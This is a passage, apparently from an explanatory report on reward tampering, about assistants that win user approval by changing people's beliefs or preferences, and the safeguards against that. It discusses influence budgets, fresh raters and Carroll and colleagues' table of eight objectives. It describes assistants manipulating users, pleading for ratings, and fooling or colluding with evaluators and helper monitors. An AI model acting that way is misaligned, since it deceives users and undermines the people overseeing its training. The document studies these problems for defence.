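The penalty also rewards the assistant for keeping people as they are. If a new hobby is about to raise v to 15, the assistant will lose 0.5 unless it talks the user out of the hobby. Developers can avoid this by measuring the shift against how the user would have developed without the assistant, which would include the hobby. But the penalty would still apply to any change that began with a good answer, such as a frank explanation that leaves someone caring less about energy and more about sleep.

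### Safeguards that do not need a label

Developers who don't know the route can try to prevent the assistant from earning reward through any change in a person. One way is to collect ratings from people who have never used the assistant. Months of conversation may have changed the beliefs, preferences or rating habits of regular users, but not of these raters.

This protects only against lasting changes. Raters have to read an answer before they judge it, and a single answer can mislead them, as happened to the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Developers could show raters the product and the evidence without the assistant's pitch, but the raters would then be judging the recommendation and not how the assistant made it. Strangers are also poor judges of personal advice, since they can't tell whether a particular user values energy at 10 or at 20.

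Hofstätter suggests another way to judge a message before it takes effect, in which a separate model summarises how an argument is meant to change the reader's beliefs and the reader decides from the summary whether to read the argument. This works only if learning how an argument would change your mind affects you less than the argument itself. Hofstätter estimates that it would roughly double the time people spend on each judgement. Nobody has tested the idea, and the summarising model would have to recognise intentions that the assistant might have learned to hide.

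Developers can also use each round of feedback to train a new model instead of improving the old one. Hofstätter cites Anthropic's use of this procedure for an early assistant. Anthropic did this to collect more data on high-scoring answers, but it also means that a model cannot raise its own reward by changing the people who rate it. This procedure doesn't suit methods in which a person guides the system during a task.

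That removes an incentive, but it may not remove the behaviour. If the first model's glowing messages earn 88% approval, the second model will learn from those ratings to write glowing messages, even though it gains nothing from what its readers come to believe. If the first model doubled its users' v, the second will learn from people with the new preference. Carroll and colleagues note a similar limit to retraining a reward model, because people whose preferences have become locked in may express them again. A fresh model therefore works better with raters whom the first model hasn't influenced.

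A helper system advises the evaluator, perhaps by pointing out an unsupported claim or warning that a message seems manipulative. It could also show the evaluator error messages that a short log leaves out. For the supplement, a helper could supply the trial results and remind the user to rate the advice rather than the assistant's manners. That would counter an inflated p and might counter b. It would help less with a doubled v, since the assistant can raise v without saying anything false.

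When an AI helper advises the evaluator, the assistant's reward still depends on what the evaluator believes, wants and reports. It now also depends on the helper's advice, so the assistant may have an incentive to fool both the evaluator and the helper. A capable assistant and helper might even cooperate against the evaluator. Using a weaker but more trustworthy helper reduces that risk, but it misses more problems.

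Shortening the period over which a system optimises is simpler. Suppose a system's reward is Bob's own rating at each step: 10 for being left alone, −100 for his first exposure to conspiracy theories, and 100 for each later one. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns a total of 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. A limit of two steps therefore removes the incentive to show him conspiracy theories, without anyone having to decide whether his beliefs or his tastes would have changed.

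But a short horizon can create other incentives. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can offer clickbait, which pleases users at first and then leaves them disillusioned with its recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait for a user who isn't yet disillusioned. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

### Limits on total influence

A limit on total influence allows some change and caps the amount. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a budget in a theoretical workshop paper. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Let θ_t be the person's preferences at time t and d a measure of distance. The gap is

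Δ_t = d(expected θ_t with the system, expected θ_t under the baseline)

The system must keep the sum of the gaps below a budget B, and each gap below a maximum δ.

If an assistant raises v from 10 by 2 a day for five days, while the baseline stays at 10, the gaps are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which add up to 30. If it doubles v on the first day, the gap is 10 on all five days, and the sum is 50. A budget of 40 would permit the gradual change and forbid the sudden one.

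Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any moment. With δ just above 10, v could double overnight. A speed limit would have to compare each day's gap with the previous day's. The formula also uses expected values, so it can fail to detect even severe polarisation. A system that is equally likely to push v to 20 or to 0 produces an average of 10, so its measured gap is zero.

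The budget also covers only preferences. Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule for factual beliefs that shape preferences: the expected error in those beliefs must not increase. Overstating the evidence breaks this rule, but correcting a user who was too sceptical does not. Neither the budget nor this rule covers pleading for five stars. Developers would again have to separate p from v to apply them.

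When nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. This version comes closer to needing no label, because a rise in purchases from 27% to 88% uses the same amount of the budget whether it came from p or from v. Accurate information also uses as much of the budget as a false claim with the same effect on choices, so a limit strict enough to stop manipulation could stop teaching too.

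Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance to later work, so a developer adopting the proposal would have to make all the contested choices.

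### The same trade-off in eight objectives

Any safeguard that scores a person who changes over time has to decide whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues used their cognitive-state model to compare eight answers. For each one, they worked out what an ideal system would do in small invented examples where it knew exactly how people would change.

Three of the four examples are Bob, Diana and the clickbait recommender. In the other, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then be unhappy and dislike the life. The table shows what the system does when people start in their original states and it plans over a fixed number of steps (at least three for Bob).

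| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Converts Bob | Pushes Derek into poetry | Uses clickbait | Nudges Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | No | At the last step | Yes |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
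| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | No | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designers choose | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every possible state, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | No | No | No | No |

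Bob's and Diana's problems have the same mathematical structure, so they get the same treatment under every objective except the one where designers choose a state for each case. Any objective that protects Bob automatically will therefore also leave Diana on the sofa.

Several safeguards closely resemble rows of this table. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty with the natural shifts reward. That reward scores recommendations as the user would have if they had never become disillusioned. The system therefore uses clickbait, because the lost trust doesn't lower its score. Current-reward-function optimisation that ignores later corrections is close to the initial reward, except that it replans with the person's latest evaluation. It would stop encouraging Derek once he hated poetry, but he would already be a poet by then. So a design can remove the direct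 incentive to change someone and still change them for the worse.

If showing ordinary news counts as the recommender's default, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all three doubtful influences, but only by doing nothing. ParetoUD still permits influence that every version of the person would accept. In the supplement example, suppose leaving the user alone is worth 0, the original user values the purchase at −1, and the persuaded user values it at 2. The assistant may not recommend the supplement, because the original user would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where no action passes this test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that real systems would then often be told to do nothing.

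The examples show that each objective can fail even when the designers know everything about how people change, which real developers never do. However, the examples are too simple to show how often these failures would happen in practice.

### Choosing with incomplete evidence

Developers with some evidence about the route can compare a narrow safeguard with a broad one. Suppose that, based on a transcript, there is a 67% chance that the assistant changed a belief, with the remaining 33% split equally between a changed preference and a reporting bias. A perfect fact-check would remove the unearned approval in 67% of cases and do nothing in the rest. A broad safeguard that removed half of the unearned approval on every route would remove less on average, but would never fail completely. If the chance of a changed belief were below 50%, the broad safeguard would also remove more on average.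 At the original 67%, combining the fact-check with a better way of collecting ratings would cover about 83% of cases if both worked perfectly.

These figures assume that the assistant keeps using the same route. Since further training can move it to another, developers should repeat the tests on people after installing a safeguard, and test for the routes they had ruled out as well.

| What is known | Where to start | What could still win unearned approval |
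|---|---|---|
| Approval falls when users see accurate evidence | Check factual claims before users see them, and give raters the evidence | Stronger desires, or pleas for good ratings |
| Approval and purchases stay high after a successful correction, and the want did not begin with the false belief | Hold preferences at a baseline when calculating reward, or penalise shifts in them | False claims, or pleas for good ratings |
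| Approval rose but costly choices did not | Stop the system asking for ratings, and change how developers collect them | False claims or stronger desires |
| Users changed, but the route is unknown | Use fresh raters and a new model each round, and cap total influence with an allowance for teaching | Answers that mislead fresh raters on first reading |
| Nobody knows whether users changed, as with the GPT-4o update | Give approval less weight in training and in the decision to launch, and compare it with expert judgement | Answers that mislead users and experts alike |
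| The route is unknown and the harm would be hard to reverse | Take users' approval out of the reward, and restrict the system until tests on people are complete | Whatever replaces approval as the reward, if the system can influence that too |
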